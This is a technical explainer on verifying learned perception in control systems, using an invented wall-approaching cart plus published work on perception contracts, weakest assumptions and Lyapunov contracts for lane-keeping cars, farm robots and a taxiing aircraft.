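# Perception contracts and conformal error bounds for learned safety detectors

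## A learned safety detector inside a control loop

A learned safety detector is software, nearly always a neural network, that estimates from sensor data whether a machine is in danger or how far from danger it is. Adaptive cruise control needs one to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a self-taxiing aircraft needs one to find its position on the taxiway from a camera image. A second program, the controller, acts on the estimate. Some estimates are wrong, and because engineers train the detector on labelled examples, it doesn't come with an error specification as a pressure gauge does.

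Perception contracts and conformal error bounds both describe a detector's errors in a form that a proof about the whole machine can use. A perception contract specifies which errors the machine can tolerate without coming to harm. A conformal bound gives a limit that the errors will stay within, with a chosen probability, without assuming a particular form for their distribution. Both start with a detector inside a feedback loop.

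### The loop

In this invented example, a cart stands on a straight track at a true distance of d metres from a wall. At every step, a camera takes a picture and the detector uses it to estimate the distance as d̂. The controller moves the cart forward 2 m if d̂ exceeds 10 m and stops it otherwise. Safety requires d ≥ 5 m at all times.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, split such a loop into four equations. With x for the true state, t for the step and e for everything in the surroundings that affects the picture, they read:

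- sensing: yₜ = g(xₜ, eₜ)
- detection: x̂ₜ = h(yₜ)
- control: uₜ = π(x̂ₜ)
- dynamics: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

The sensor g produces an observation y, the detector h turns it into an estimate x̂, the control policy π picks an action u, and the dynamics f carry the system to its next state. Engineers wrote π, and f comes from mechanics. Nobody has a usable formula for g, because it would have to model the optics, the light and the paint on the wall. For the cart, the four functions combine into one update rule: dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 2 if h(g(dₜ, eₜ)) > 10, and dₜ₊₁ = dₜ otherwise. An error at one step therefore changes where the camera takes its next picture.

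Peper and colleagues draw e afresh at every step, while Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, hold it fixed throughout. The choice matters because fog that lasts the whole journey can push every estimate in the same direction, whereas the effects of fresh draws may cancel out.

A run is one trajectory of this loop from its start to a fixed horizon. The ground truth is the actual value of the quantity the detector estimates, here d. A safety predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the true state that the safety argument depends on. The cart has two safety predicates. The first, d ≥ 5 m, is the requirement itself, and the second, d > 10 m, is the condition the controller uses d̂ to check before the cart moves. For the second predicate, a missed hazard occurs when d̂ > 10 m although d ≤ 10 m, so the detector in effect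 reports "safe" when the predicate is violated. A false alarm is the opposite error, d̂ ≤ 10 m although d > 10 m, and it delays the cart.

A single missed hazard may do no harm, but consecutive errors can take the cart past its limit. Suppose the cart is at 10 m and the detector returns 10.5 m at three steps in a row. The cart rolls to 8 m, then 6 m, then 4 m, which is 1 m past the limit. The detector's errors at the three steps were 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 m, and the first would have looked like ordinary measurement noise.

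To prove safety, a verifier usually looks for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. With a perfect detector the set d ≥ 5 is one. A cart between 5 and 10 m stays where it is, and a cart beyond 10 m ends its step beyond 8 m. That settles the matter for runs of any length. (Some authors use the word more loosely. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, call any set that contains all reachable configurations an invariant, and add "inductive" when the set also contains all the initial configurations and no step leads out of it.)

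The other common tool is the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time. If the cart starts between 12 and 13 m, then with a perfect detector it is between 10 and 11 m after one step and between 8 and 10 m after two, and it moves no further. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a system as safe if, for every permitted starting state and every environment in the stated range, no reachable state is unsafe.

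Both arguments about the cart depend on the assumption that d̂ = d. The vision-based cruise controller of Miao and colleagues is in effect a full-sized version of the cart, and in one of their simulated bad-weather scenes the object detector did not detect the vehicle ahead.

### Images and latent states

Some robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop under the robot's actions. In these robots, the safety detector reads the world model's latent state instead of the camera image. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe the parts of this system in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* An encoder compresses the observation into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state z. A transition function predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The detector is a safety classifier that maps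 z to a single number, which should be negative when the situation is unsafe. In *AnySafe* (2025), the encoder also takes the previous latent state, so z carries some memory.

The equations don't change, because h becomes the encoder followed by the classifier. But an engineer chooses what the entries of the state x represent, such as distance and speed, while training determines the entries of the latent state z. There may be no entry of z, or combination of entries, that corresponds to the distance from the wall.

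*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls the set of true states that share one latent value a fiber. It proves that if an action is safe from one state in a fiber and hazardous from another, every detector that uses only the latent value and the action is wrong about at least one of them, because equal inputs give equal outputs. The paper separates cases where the image lacks the information needed to distinguish the states from cases where the encoder discarded it. Another encoder can fix only the latter. If a blank white wall fills the frame identically at 6 m and at 12 m, no network can tell the two apart from the image, and any single distance it returns is off by at least 3 m in one of the cases.

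### Why nobody can verify the network on its own

The main obstacle to proving the detector correct is that someone has to supply the set of inputs the proof will cover. A network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a desired property of the outputs. It returns a proof that the property holds for every input in the set, or a counterexample, or sometimes no verdict. Size is a further obstacle, since perception networks can have billions of parameters, as Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*.

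For the cart, the property would be that h returns at most 10 for every image that shows a wall within 10 m. Stating this formally requires specifying which arrays of pixels show such a wall. Every matrix of colour values is technically an image and few of them make sense, but, in the words of *CAMUS* (2019), "one cannot describe which ones". Breaking the concept into parts does not help. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining "pedestrian" by leg, torso, arm and head, but each of those terms then needs its own definition in pixels. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, call the formal specification of such properties impossible. One reason to agree is that a rule that picked out exactly the images of walls within 10 m would already be a detector, so there would be no need to train a network.

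One response is to replace the camera with something that has a formula. Serrano and colleagues studied a network P that estimates the distance from a car to a lane marker. They trained a second network, G, to generate the 16 × 16 pixel image for a given distance d and yaw angle θ, and fed its output into P. They divided the distances and angles into a grid of 400 small cells, and a solver tried to prove that |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 m for all values in each cell. The solver returned a proof, a counterexample or no verdict for each one. A counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can understand it without looking at an image.

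*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) takes this approach for the whole loop. It replaces the camera with a learned surrogate and bounds the next states over all observations that the surrogate can produce. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds its map from states to images out of geometric perturbations. Both methods give proofs, but only about generated images. If G never produces glare, the proof does not cover glare, and whether G produces what the camera would have recorded is again an empirical question.

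A verifier can take a simpler approach that doesn't require a description of the images, because perception passes only the estimate x̂ to the rest of the system. The verifier needs only a statement of the range in which x̂ lies when the true state is x. Hsieh and colleagues make a related observation that lanes are hard to define by pixel intensity, although the requirement that the car stay inside its lane is clear.

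If d̂ is never off by more than 1 m, then d > 9 whenever the cart moves, because it moves only when d̂ > 10. It therefore ends its step with d > 7, so d ≥ 5 remains an invariant. This argument uses the bound on the error in d̂ and doesn't refer to pixels. A perception contract is the general form of such a bound.

Mitra and colleagues stress that such a statement is not a specification of the network's inputs and outputs. One of its two sides, the ground truth, is not an input to the network, so no network verifier can check the statement. Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can formally prove that the real detector obeys it, and that it can only be tested against labelled data. This is a real loss, but a smaller one than it sounds, because someone with a tape measure can find out how far d̂ is from d.

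### Robustness and accuracy

Two familiar claims about networks cannot replace a statement of this kind. The first is local robustness, which is what most verification work on perception networks has established. It means that, for a fixed image y and a small number ε, no perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < ε changes the network's answer on y + δ (or, for a numerical output, changes it by much). This rules out some adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered invisibly to cause an error, but it does not guarantee that the answer on y was right. A detector that returns the same distance for every image is locally robust at every image and for every ε, yet the cart hits the wall if that distance is 11 m and never moves if it is 3 m. Estornell and colleagues add that small independent changes to pixels are a poor model of real-world changes, since a shift of viewpoint alters many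 pixels together.

Test accuracy does at least measure how often the detector is right. But a test set is finite, so it gives what Serrano and colleagues call a "necessarily incomplete picture" of the conditions the system will meet. Perhaps more important for a safety argument, accuracy is an average, so it can hide failures in the cases that matter.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A simple classifier on features of the ordinary colour image labelled 87% of the evaluation examples correctly, and 96.9% with an infrared camera. The gap was wider in balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on safe and on unsafe examples, which was 62.6% with colour images and 98.3% with infrared. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on that measure. The evaluation set was small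 (a tenth of 40 recorded trajectories), so the decimals are unreliable, but the robot's behaviour also showed a large difference. Over 20 trials, the safety filter that used only colour images failed to prevent overheating 85% of the time, while the filter that also had infrared images prevented it every time.

Their second task shows the difference between recognising a failure and predicting it. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that might hold rice. A classifier recognised spills from colour images with 99.4% accuracy once the rice was out. But in 50 trials with a filled bottle, the world model trained on colour images gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, this happened for only one sequence. The 99.4% figure is presumably sound, but it doesn't measure how well the system predicts spills, which the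 controller needs in order to act before they happen.

### True value plus error

The practice of treating a learned detector as a sensor with a bounded error goes back, in this literature, to Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*. They consider a system with known linear dynamics whose state x reaches the controller only through images z = q(x), where q is unknown. A learned map p extracts part of the state from the image, and they write its output as

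p(z) = Cx + e,

where the matrix C picks out the quantities of interest, such as position, and e is the error. As an equation this is empty, since any output whatever equals the true value plus the difference between the two. The content lies in a bound on e. Once there is one, the image disappears from the problem and the controller faces an ordinary noisy sensor, for which control theory has had methods for decades.

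Dean and colleagues derive the bound from smoothness. They assume that within some radius of each training state the error changes by at most S per unit of distance. If R is the largest error on the training data, then the error at a state a distance r away from that data is at most R + S·r. This leads into a circle, because the bound holds only near the training data, while the system stays near the training data only if the errors are small. They get out of it with a property of the controller. Let D be the deviation from the training data that would occur without any perception error, and let Φ measure how strongly the controller turns perception errors into further deviation. Then

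deviation ≤ D + Φ·‖e‖ and ‖e‖ ≤ R + S·deviation,

and substitution gives ‖e‖ ≤ (R + S·D)/(1 − S·Φ), provided that S·Φ < 1 and that the deviation stays within the radius. With invented values R = 0.1 m, D = 0.5 m, S = 0.2 and Φ = 2, the error never exceeds about 0.33 m. With Φ = 5 the denominator is zero and there is no bound, although the detector is exactly the same. How wrong a detector will be thus depends in part on the controller that uses it.

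Their simulations, some of which used dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA, fit this account. Controllers designed with the condition on Φ kept the system near the training data. Standard designs that ignored the condition steered the system away from that data, and both perception and control then failed.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended the model to nonlinear systems. They write x̂ = x + e(x) and require e(x) to lie in a known bounded set that may depend on the observation, so a foggy image can have a wider bound than a clear one. They also assume that the observation determines the state uniquely, which is false for the white wall that looks the same at 6 m and at 12 m.

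*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) still assumes bounded error when verifying perception-based controllers, and leaves probabilistic errors to future work. Peper and colleagues object that this assumption is too rigid for environments that vary. Mitra and colleagues find that a single error bound works in fairly stationary surroundings but becomes too restrictive as the variation grows. For example, suppose the cart's detector is accurate to 0.2 m near the wall and to 4 m at a distance of 50 m. A single bound for all distances has to be 4 m, and then the proof fails, because the cart might advance from just over 6 m and end just over 4 m from the wall. But a 4 m error at a distance of 50 m is harmless, since the controller gives the same command for 46 m as for 54 m.

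## Perception contracts: which errors a system can tolerate

A perception contract can set a different condition for each state instead of a single error bound. Engineers derive the contract from the controller and the safety requirement before they consider the detector.

### The cart's contract

For the cart, the derivation takes a few lines. Take the invariant d ≥ 5 and ask which estimates keep the cart inside it. If d̂ ≤ 10, the controller stops the cart and d doesn't change, so any such estimate is acceptable. If d̂ > 10, the cart moves to d − 2, which is at least 5 only if d ≥ 7. The contract is therefore

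d ≥ 7 or d̂ ≤ 10.

The cart is still in the invariant after the next step if and only if the pair (d, d̂) satisfies this condition. When the cart received an estimate of 10.5 m at 10, 8 and 6 m from the wall, the first two estimates were therefore acceptable, and the third took it past its limit.

A pair breaks the contract only if d < 7 and d̂ > 10, which requires an overestimate of more than 3 m. A detector that never overestimates by more than 3 m therefore satisfies the contract at every distance. The contract sets no limit on underestimates because it concerns safety, not usefulness.

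The same derivation shows why a raw error rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose the detector only has to label each picture "safe" when d > 10 m. A wrong "safe" label between 7 and 10 m is a missed hazard, but it does no harm because the cart still ends its step at 5 m or more. Consider two invented detectors tested on 1,000 pictures at evenly spaced distances between 5 and 15 m. Detector A adds 2.9 m to every distance, so it mislabels all the pictures between 7.1 and 10 m, which is 29% of the set, yet the cart is safe in every run. Detector B is right about 999 pictures but returns 12 m for one taken at 6 m. Its error rate is only 0.1%, but a cart relying on it at that position ends its step 4 m from the wall.

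The contract also changes with the controller, even when the detector stays the same. If an engineer lowers the controller's threshold from 10 m to 8 m, the contract becomes "d ≥ 7 or d̂ ≤ 8", and the largest harmless uniform overestimate shrinks from 3 m to 1 m.

### Two definitions

The general definition comes from Astorga and colleagues. In their model the controller and its environment take turns. A configuration records whose turn it is, the last command, the controller's internal state, the true value p of whatever the detector estimates, and the latent variables, which are all other facts about the environment, such as the wetness of the road. On its turn the controller reads an estimate p̂ and issues a command. The estimate *preserves the invariant* at a configuration if every configuration that the controller can move to after reading p̂ still satisfies the invariant. A perception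 contract is then a predicate C(p, p̂), written in some chosen logic, with this property:

if C(p, p̂) holds, then p̂ preserves the invariant at every configuration in the invariant where it is the controller's turn and the true value is p.

This requirement is demanding. Because the predicate depends only on p and p̂, an acceptable estimate must be tolerable for every value of the latent variables that the invariant allows.

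In 2022, a year before that definition, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, had used a set-valued map M, which assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates. With g for the sensor, h for the detector, π for the control policy and f for the dynamics, their two definitions read:

- M is an *abstraction* of the perception system if h(g(x, e)) ∈ M(x) for every state x and every environment e.
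- M *preserves* the invariant I if f(x, π(x̂)) ∈ I for every x ∈ I and every x̂ ∈ M(x).

In this notation, the same contract for the cart is that M(d) contains every estimate when d ≥ 7, and only the estimates up to 10 m when 5 ≤ d < 7.

Later work calls the first property conformance and the second correctness. Miao and colleagues define a contract as having both properties, but they require conformance only for states in the invariant and for a stated set of environments. Astorga and colleagues call a predicate a contract if it is correct, whether or not a given detector conforms to it. Their definition is more convenient because it lets us say that a detector breaks its contract.

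Peper and colleagues describe perception contracts as assumed bounds on the estimator's accuracy. This description fits the cart's 3 m limit, but it is too narrow for the contract itself, which sets no bound on accuracy when d ≥ 7.

### The safety theorem

The main theorem of Astorga and colleagues derives the safety of the real system from four premises:

1. The model of the environment simulates the real environment.
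2. The controller and the model, with perfect perception, have an inductive invariant, and every configuration in it is safe.
3. C is a perception contract with respect to that invariant.
4. In every configuration that the real system can reach, the sensor and the detector produce an estimate that satisfies C.

The model simulates the real environment if real states can be paired with model states so that three conditions hold. Paired states must agree on p, and every initial real state must have an initial model state as a partner. Whenever the real environment responds to a command by moving to a new state, the model must also be able to respond to that command by moving to a partner of the new state. The model may have behaviours that the real environment lacks, but not the reverse.

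The proof shows by induction on the number of steps that every real state the system reaches has a partner in the model that satisfies the invariant. At the start, the partner exists by premise 1 and satisfies the invariant by premise 2. Suppose the claim holds after some number of steps. If the controller moves next, the estimate satisfies C by premise 4. The partner has the same p, so the resulting command keeps the partner in the invariant by premise 3. If the environment moves next, the model can match the real move by premise 1, and the matching move stays in the invariant by premise 2. Safety depends only on p and the controller's state, which each real state shares with its partner, so the real system is safe at every step.

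The theorem as printed requires only "an invariant", but the definitions before it assume an inductive one, and the proof fails without it. For example, with perfect perception the cart reaches only configurations where d ≥ 5, so "d ≥ 5 on every turn" is an invariant, though not an inductive one. A cart at 6 m that has just received the command to move forward still satisfies it, because the cart hasn't moved yet. Every estimate therefore preserves this invariant and the corresponding contract excludes nothing, even though the cart's next move takes it to 4 m. The inductive version also requires d ≥ 7 whenever the pending command is to move forward, and the cart's contract follows from this added condition.

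Premise 1 is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with perception. Suppose the track slopes slightly, so that the cart sometimes rolls 2.5 m in a step instead of 2 m. At 7 m an estimate of 11 m satisfies the contract, but the cart can end up at 4.5 m because the model of its motion is wrong. The proof would hold again if the model allowed any step up to 2.5 m and the contract became "d ≥ 7.5 or d̂ ≤ 10". Astorga and colleagues recommend similarly permissive models for cars, such as one that allows some skidding without describing the wet road that causes it. But premises 1 and 4 are still assumptions about the physical world, which a proof about the controller cannot establish.

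### Learning a contract from examples

A person can derive a contract for the cart by hand. For a car with nonlinear steering, the set of all tolerable pairs (p, p̂) may be too intricate for any reasonable logic to express, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write even a simpler contract that covers the errors of a trained network. They therefore use a program to search for a contract. The program runs the detector on images with known true values and keeps the pairs that preserve the invariant. It must then find a formula that holds for all these pairs and is provably a contract.

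The search uses counterexample-guided synthesis, which alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner builds a decision tree that correctly separates all the acceptable and unacceptable pairs found so far. The tests in the tree compare sums and differences of the variables with constants. The verifier, the optimisation solver Gurobi, then looks for a pair that the tree accepts, with its configuration in the invariant, whose estimate leads to a command that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the pair becomes a new unacceptable example and the learner builds a new tree. Otherwise the tree is a contract.

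Suppose the cart's images yield the acceptable pairs (12, 12.3), (8, 10.4) and (6, 6.2), where the first number is the true distance. Suppose also that the learner puts each threshold halfway between the nearest examples on either side.

- With no unacceptable examples, the learner accepts everything. The verifier returns (6, 11), which would take the cart to 4 m.
- The errors d̂ − d of the acceptable pairs are 0.3, 2.4 and 0.2 m, and the new pair has an error of 5 m. The learner proposes d̂ − d ≤ 3.7. The verifier returns (6.5, 10.1), with an error of 3.6 m.
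- The learner proposes d̂ − d ≤ 3.0. The verifier finds no counterexample, because a cart closer than 7 m now always gets an estimate below 10 m.

The resulting contract is valid but stricter than necessary, since it excludes the harmless pair (8, 12). The learner left that pair out because the detector never produced it.

A contract that the program learned for a simulated car looks less tidy. It covers the region where the car is y = 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the lane's centre line and points towards it, at an angle θ between −0.16 and −0.10 radians. The detector's outputs d and ψ estimate −y and −θ. The contract reads:

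if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132.

The error in position is y + d, and the error in heading is θ + ψ. With perfect perception, d = −y and ψ = −θ, so the two errors add up to zero, the last clause applies, and 0 < 0.132 holds. If the sum of the errors is less than 0.163, the heading error has to stay below 0.132 radians, about 7.6°. A larger sum is acceptable only if it is below 0.415 and a further condition holds. Large negative errors are acceptable in this region, which makes sense because the steering formula turns a negative error into a sharper turn towards the centre line.

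### Experiments with a car and a farm robot

In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues tested their method on two simulated vehicles, an electric car that has to stay in its lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. They divided the range of positions and headings into cells and made M(x) a ball in each cell. They set the ball's centre by linear regression on the detector's outputs, so a detector with a constant bias got a ball with the same bias. They set the radius from the safety requirement, using a solver to find the harmful estimate nearest to the centre and stopping the ball just short of it. M is therefore correct by construction, but the detector's actual outputs can still fall outside it. They estimated the share that fall inside, which they call the precision, from at least 300 images per cell.

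For the car, which used the LaneNet network to detect lanes, precision exceeded 90% in several of the 160 cells of the finest grid. It rose as the cells got smaller and when the test covered one type of road instead of three. Surprisingly, precision was very low when the car was near the centre of the lane and pointing straight ahead, the safest position for a car.

The cause was the invariant rather than the detector. The invariant required that a tracking error V, which combines the distance from the centre line with the heading angle, never increase. On the centre line V is zero, so only an almost exact estimate keeps it from increasing. If a car is 1 cm to the right of the line and the detector places it 1 cm to the left, the controller steers right and V grows. So no contract for this invariant can include the estimates of a real detector, even though the car is in no danger.

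The cart has the same problem if its invariant is d > 8. With perfect perception, a cart that starts beyond 8 m stays beyond 8 m. But the contract becomes "d > 10 or d̂ ≤ 10", which forbids every missed hazard, however small the error behind it. For an invariant d > c, with c between 5 and 8, the cart tolerates a uniform overestimate of 8 − c metres. Any tolerance for perception errors comes from slack in the invariant, so the strictest invariant that perfect perception can maintain is the worst basis for a contract.

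Astorga and colleagues respond by relaxing the invariant. They let V rise freely as long as it stays below a threshold ρ, so its new value must be at most max(V, ρ). With ρ = 1, the car still never gets further than 1.23 m from the centre line, because V starts at no more than about 1.23. The edge of the lane is 2 m away. Hsieh and colleagues had tested a different relaxation, which required only V ≤ 1.27. It removed the patch of low precision in the middle of the map but not the low precision in the corners, where the car is far from the centre line and points away from it. Those states are truly unsafe with this detector.

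For the 2023 experiments, Astorga and colleagues used the same two kinds of vehicle, again in simulation. They collected 24,144 labelled images for the car on three types of road and in two lighting conditions. For the robot, they collected 7,733 in several kinds of crop field. They divided the car's states into 40 regions and the robot's into 25. A region counts as safe if every training estimate in it preserves the invariant. With the relaxed invariant, 30 of the car's regions and 14 of the robot's were safe.

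When contracts could refer to true and estimated values separately, the program found them for all 25 regions of the robot and, when the car's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s, for all 40 regions of the car. At constant speed it found contracts for 33 of the car's 40 regions. (According to the paper's text, it succeeded in every safe region at constant speed too, but the table gives 26 of 30.) When the tests in the tree could use only the errors, the program still succeeded in all the robot's safe regions but in only 4 of the 11 unsafe ones. With the strict invariant, it found contracts for 31 of the car's 40 regions.

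They then tested the contracts on new images from 800 simulated drives of the car and 400 of the robot. For each image, they checked whether the contract accepted the estimate and whether the estimate preserved the invariant. The table gives the share of images for which the two results matched, for contracts on true and estimated values.

| | Safe regions | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|
| Car, strict invariant | 91.58% | 53.58% |
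| Car, relaxed invariant | 99.89% | 88.57% |
| Robot, relaxed invariant | 100% | 99.49% |

Astorga and colleagues also call this share precision, but Hsieh and colleagues measured a different quantity. Here, an estimate that breaks the invariant counts as a success if the contract rejects it. The 99.89% is therefore not the share of estimates that conformed, and a detector could break its contract often while the figure stayed high. A verified contract cannot accept a harmful estimate within the model, so the disagreements should all be harmless estimates that the contract rejects. The figures mostly measure how much too strict a contract learned from one set of images is for another set.

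Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions, and it sometimes returned counterexamples that the candidate contract already excluded. When it returned only such counterexamples, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract as verified, though they concede that this is technically not a proof.

For comparison, they also ran the 2022 method on the car, where it took about 5 seconds per region instead of more than 90. Its balls included on average 95% of the harmless training estimates in safe regions, but only 51% in unsafe regions and none in the worst one. The decision trees included nearly all of them, as the search requires. A ball around a regression line is a poor fit for a set of tolerable errors that may be unlimited on one side.

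### Checking a detector against its contract

Premise 4, conformance, is the method's weakest point because engineers can only test it. Hsieh and colleagues say they cannot guarantee it for the maps they construct. Simulations by Miao and colleagues suggest that safety depends heavily on it. In 45 driving scenarios where perception errors had led to a crash or a lane departure, they added a correction based on an inverse contract, which maps each estimate to the true states that could have produced it. The correction kept the car safe in 33 scenarios. In the other 12, the logs contained true states outside the set that the map gave.

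Astorga and colleagues answer that a contract at least makes testing more informative. A test drive that ends without an accident shows only that the detector's errors were harmless on that drive. In one of their images, LaneNet detected two lanes on a road that had three, so the car, in the rightmost lane, held its course when it should have steered right. At low speed this did not break the invariant, and anyone watching only the car's behaviour would have passed the image. At a higher speed the same estimate would have broken the invariant. A contract has to hold at all the speeds the invariant allows, so checking the estimate against the contract exposes the error even on the slow drive. Testers can also search for images that make the detector break the contract, instead of waiting for an accident.

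This seems right, but it improves the tests without turning them into a proof. The statistical evidence that a given number of test images provides about conformance depends on how the testers chose the images.

A second objection is that checking a contract requires the ground truth, which the system lacks. Astorga and colleagues liken the true value to a ghost variable, which appears in the proof about a program but not in the program itself. For tests, they propose using places with extra sensors that record the vehicle's position and heading. Mitra and colleagues add that a simulator provides the true values for free, and that instrumented real-world trials provide them at a higher cost. These replies apply before deployment. On an ordinary road, p is unknown, so nobody can evaluate C(p, p̂) and the contract cannot serve directly as an alarm.

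### Assumptions generated without an invariant

Someone has to choose the invariant before a contract can exist, and the centre-line example shows what a bad choice costs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid the choice. They start from the safety property itself and compute the weakest assumption about perception, a condition A such that, for every possible perception component,

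the whole system satisfies the safety property if and only if the component satisfies A.

Meeting a perception contract is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A system may still be safe when its detector breaks the contract, perhaps because the invariant was stricter than it had to be. If the detector breaks the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, however, a violation becomes possible.

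A is computed from a finite-state model of the controller and the dynamics that leaves out the camera and the network. In this model, estimates may take any value at any time. The algorithm marks the states that violate the safety property, then works backwards to mark every state from which a violation follows before the detector can produce another estimate. The assumption forbids exactly the estimates that lead into marked states. The computation uses no images, whereas the 2022 maps and the 2023 decision trees both depend on the detector's training or test data. However, all quantities have to be divided into intervals, so the "if and only if" is exact for the simplified model.

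Applying this to the cart gives nothing new, because d ≥ 5 is already the largest set in which the cart can be kept safe. The weakest assumption is the cart's contract, that d̂ ≤ 10 whenever d < 7.

Their own example is an aircraft that taxis using TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates the distance from the centre line and the heading error. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and 35° of its direction. The coarsest version divides each quantity into three intervals, so the network has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and points outwards by more than about 12°, three of the nine outputs are acceptable. Only one of them is accurate, but all three make the controller turn left. As with the cart, the estimate may be wrong as long as the command is right. Mitra and colleagues point out that such rules relate true values to estimates,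 so they resemble perception contracts.

The method also works with finer intervals. With 303 possible outputs, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, and the method computed a 301-state assumption in 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues criticise the 2022 method for measuring only empirically how close the real network comes to the abstraction. But they too call it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption. Their method does have an advantage at run time, because they can compute a second assumption that involves only estimates. For a cart that starts between 12 and 13 m from the wall, this assumption would be that the detector returns more than 10 m at most three times in the whole run. Three moves take the cart to 6 m at worst, and a fourth could take it to 4 m. A simple counter can enforce this limit without access to d, and it never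 intervenes if the detector is perfect, because the cart then moves at most twice.

An assumption about estimates alone is stricter than one that may also refer to true values, and for some systems no estimates satisfy it. For the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability that a monitor of this kind would find a violation, based on the network's error frequencies on 11,108 images. The probability approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The safety guarantee holds because the system aborts when the monitor finds a violation. Aborting is acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway, which can stop, but the guarantee is of little use to a system that has no safe way to abort.

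## Contracts learned from data: operating domains and inverse contracts

The experiments with cars and farm robots fixed the range of roads and lighting before the search for a contract began. If the detector fails in one part of that range, for example when the sun is low, there may be no contract loose enough for the detector and strict enough for the controller. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) shrink the range until a contract exists, and they claim a guarantee for the operating domain that remains.

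### The Lyapunov condition

An invariant keeps a system inside a safe set. Li and colleagues also want to prove that the system reaches a target, such as the glide path to a runway. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a non-negative number to every state. V is at most some constant c inside the target set X\* and greater than c everywhere else. If every possible motion outside the target decreases V, the system converges to the target.

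They work in continuous time, where the state changes at the rate ẋ = f(x, x̂) and f now includes the controller. A contract replaces the single estimate x̂ with the set M(x), so the state may move at any rate in the set f(x, M(x)). The Lyapunov condition for this set-valued system is

∇V(x) · v ≤ −W(x) for every x and every v in f(x, M(x)),

where W is a continuous function that is zero in the target and positive outside it. The left side is the rate at which V changes when the state moves at rate v, so V has to fall even if the detector returns the worst estimate that M allows. A map M is a *Lyapunov perception contract* for a set of environments E if it meets this condition, which serves as correctness, and if the detector conforms to it for every state and every environment in E. The real system then converges too, because its actual rate of change is always one of those in the set.

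Suppose the cart now has to park at a mark on its track. Let x be its offset from the mark in metres, and let the controller set the velocity to −x̂ metres per second. With V = x²/2, the rate of change of V is −x·x̂. If the detector's error is at most r(x), this rate is at most −x² + |x|·r(x), which is negative exactly when r(x) < |x|. The error the cart can tolerate therefore shrinks as it approaches the mark.

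The target is |x| ≤ 0.5 m. In clear air, errors are at most 0.2 + 0.1|x|, and the condition holds everywhere outside the target. In fog, errors can reach 0.6 + 0.1|x|, and the condition fails when |x| is between 0.5 and 0.67 m, so the cart may stall just short of the target.

### Fitting the contract and shrinking the domain

Li and colleagues represent M(x) as a ball with a centre c(x) and a radius r(x). The user supplies a range of states, a range of environments E and a target conformance p₀, which is the share of estimates that should fall inside the ball. The algorithm then works as follows:

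1. It draws n pairs of a state and an environment from a distribution D that the user has chosen, and runs the detector on each.
2. It fits c(x) to the estimates by regression, as Hsieh and colleagues did in 2022.
3. It fits r(x) by quantile regression to the distances between the estimates and c(x), so that a share p₀ + ε of the samples lies inside the ball. The margin ε allows for sampling error.
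4. It checks the Lyapunov condition.
5. If the check fails, it shrinks E towards a nominal environment in which the system works, and returns to step 1.

Quantile regression differs from ordinary regression in how it penalises errors. To find a radius that contains 91% of the samples, it applies a penalty of 0.91 for every centimetre by which the radius falls short of a sample and 0.09 for every centimetre by which it exceeds one. Enlarging the radius reduces the total penalty until 91% of the samples are inside.

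To run the check, the algorithm divides the state space into small cells and bounds the rate of change of V over each cell with CROWN, a tool that propagates linear upper and lower bounds through a computation. The parking cart, worked here with cruder interval bounds, shows why the cells have to be small. In clear air, for offsets between 0.5 and 1 m, x² is at least 0.25 and |x|·r(x) is at most 1 × 0.3. The upper bound on the rate is therefore −0.25 + 0.3, or +0.05, and the check fails although V falls everywhere in that cell. For a cell from 0.5 to 0.6 m, the bound is −0.25 + 0.6 × 0.26, or about −0.09, and the check succeeds. In fog, V can rise near the target, so the check fails however fine the grid is, and the algorithm has to remove the fog from the domain.

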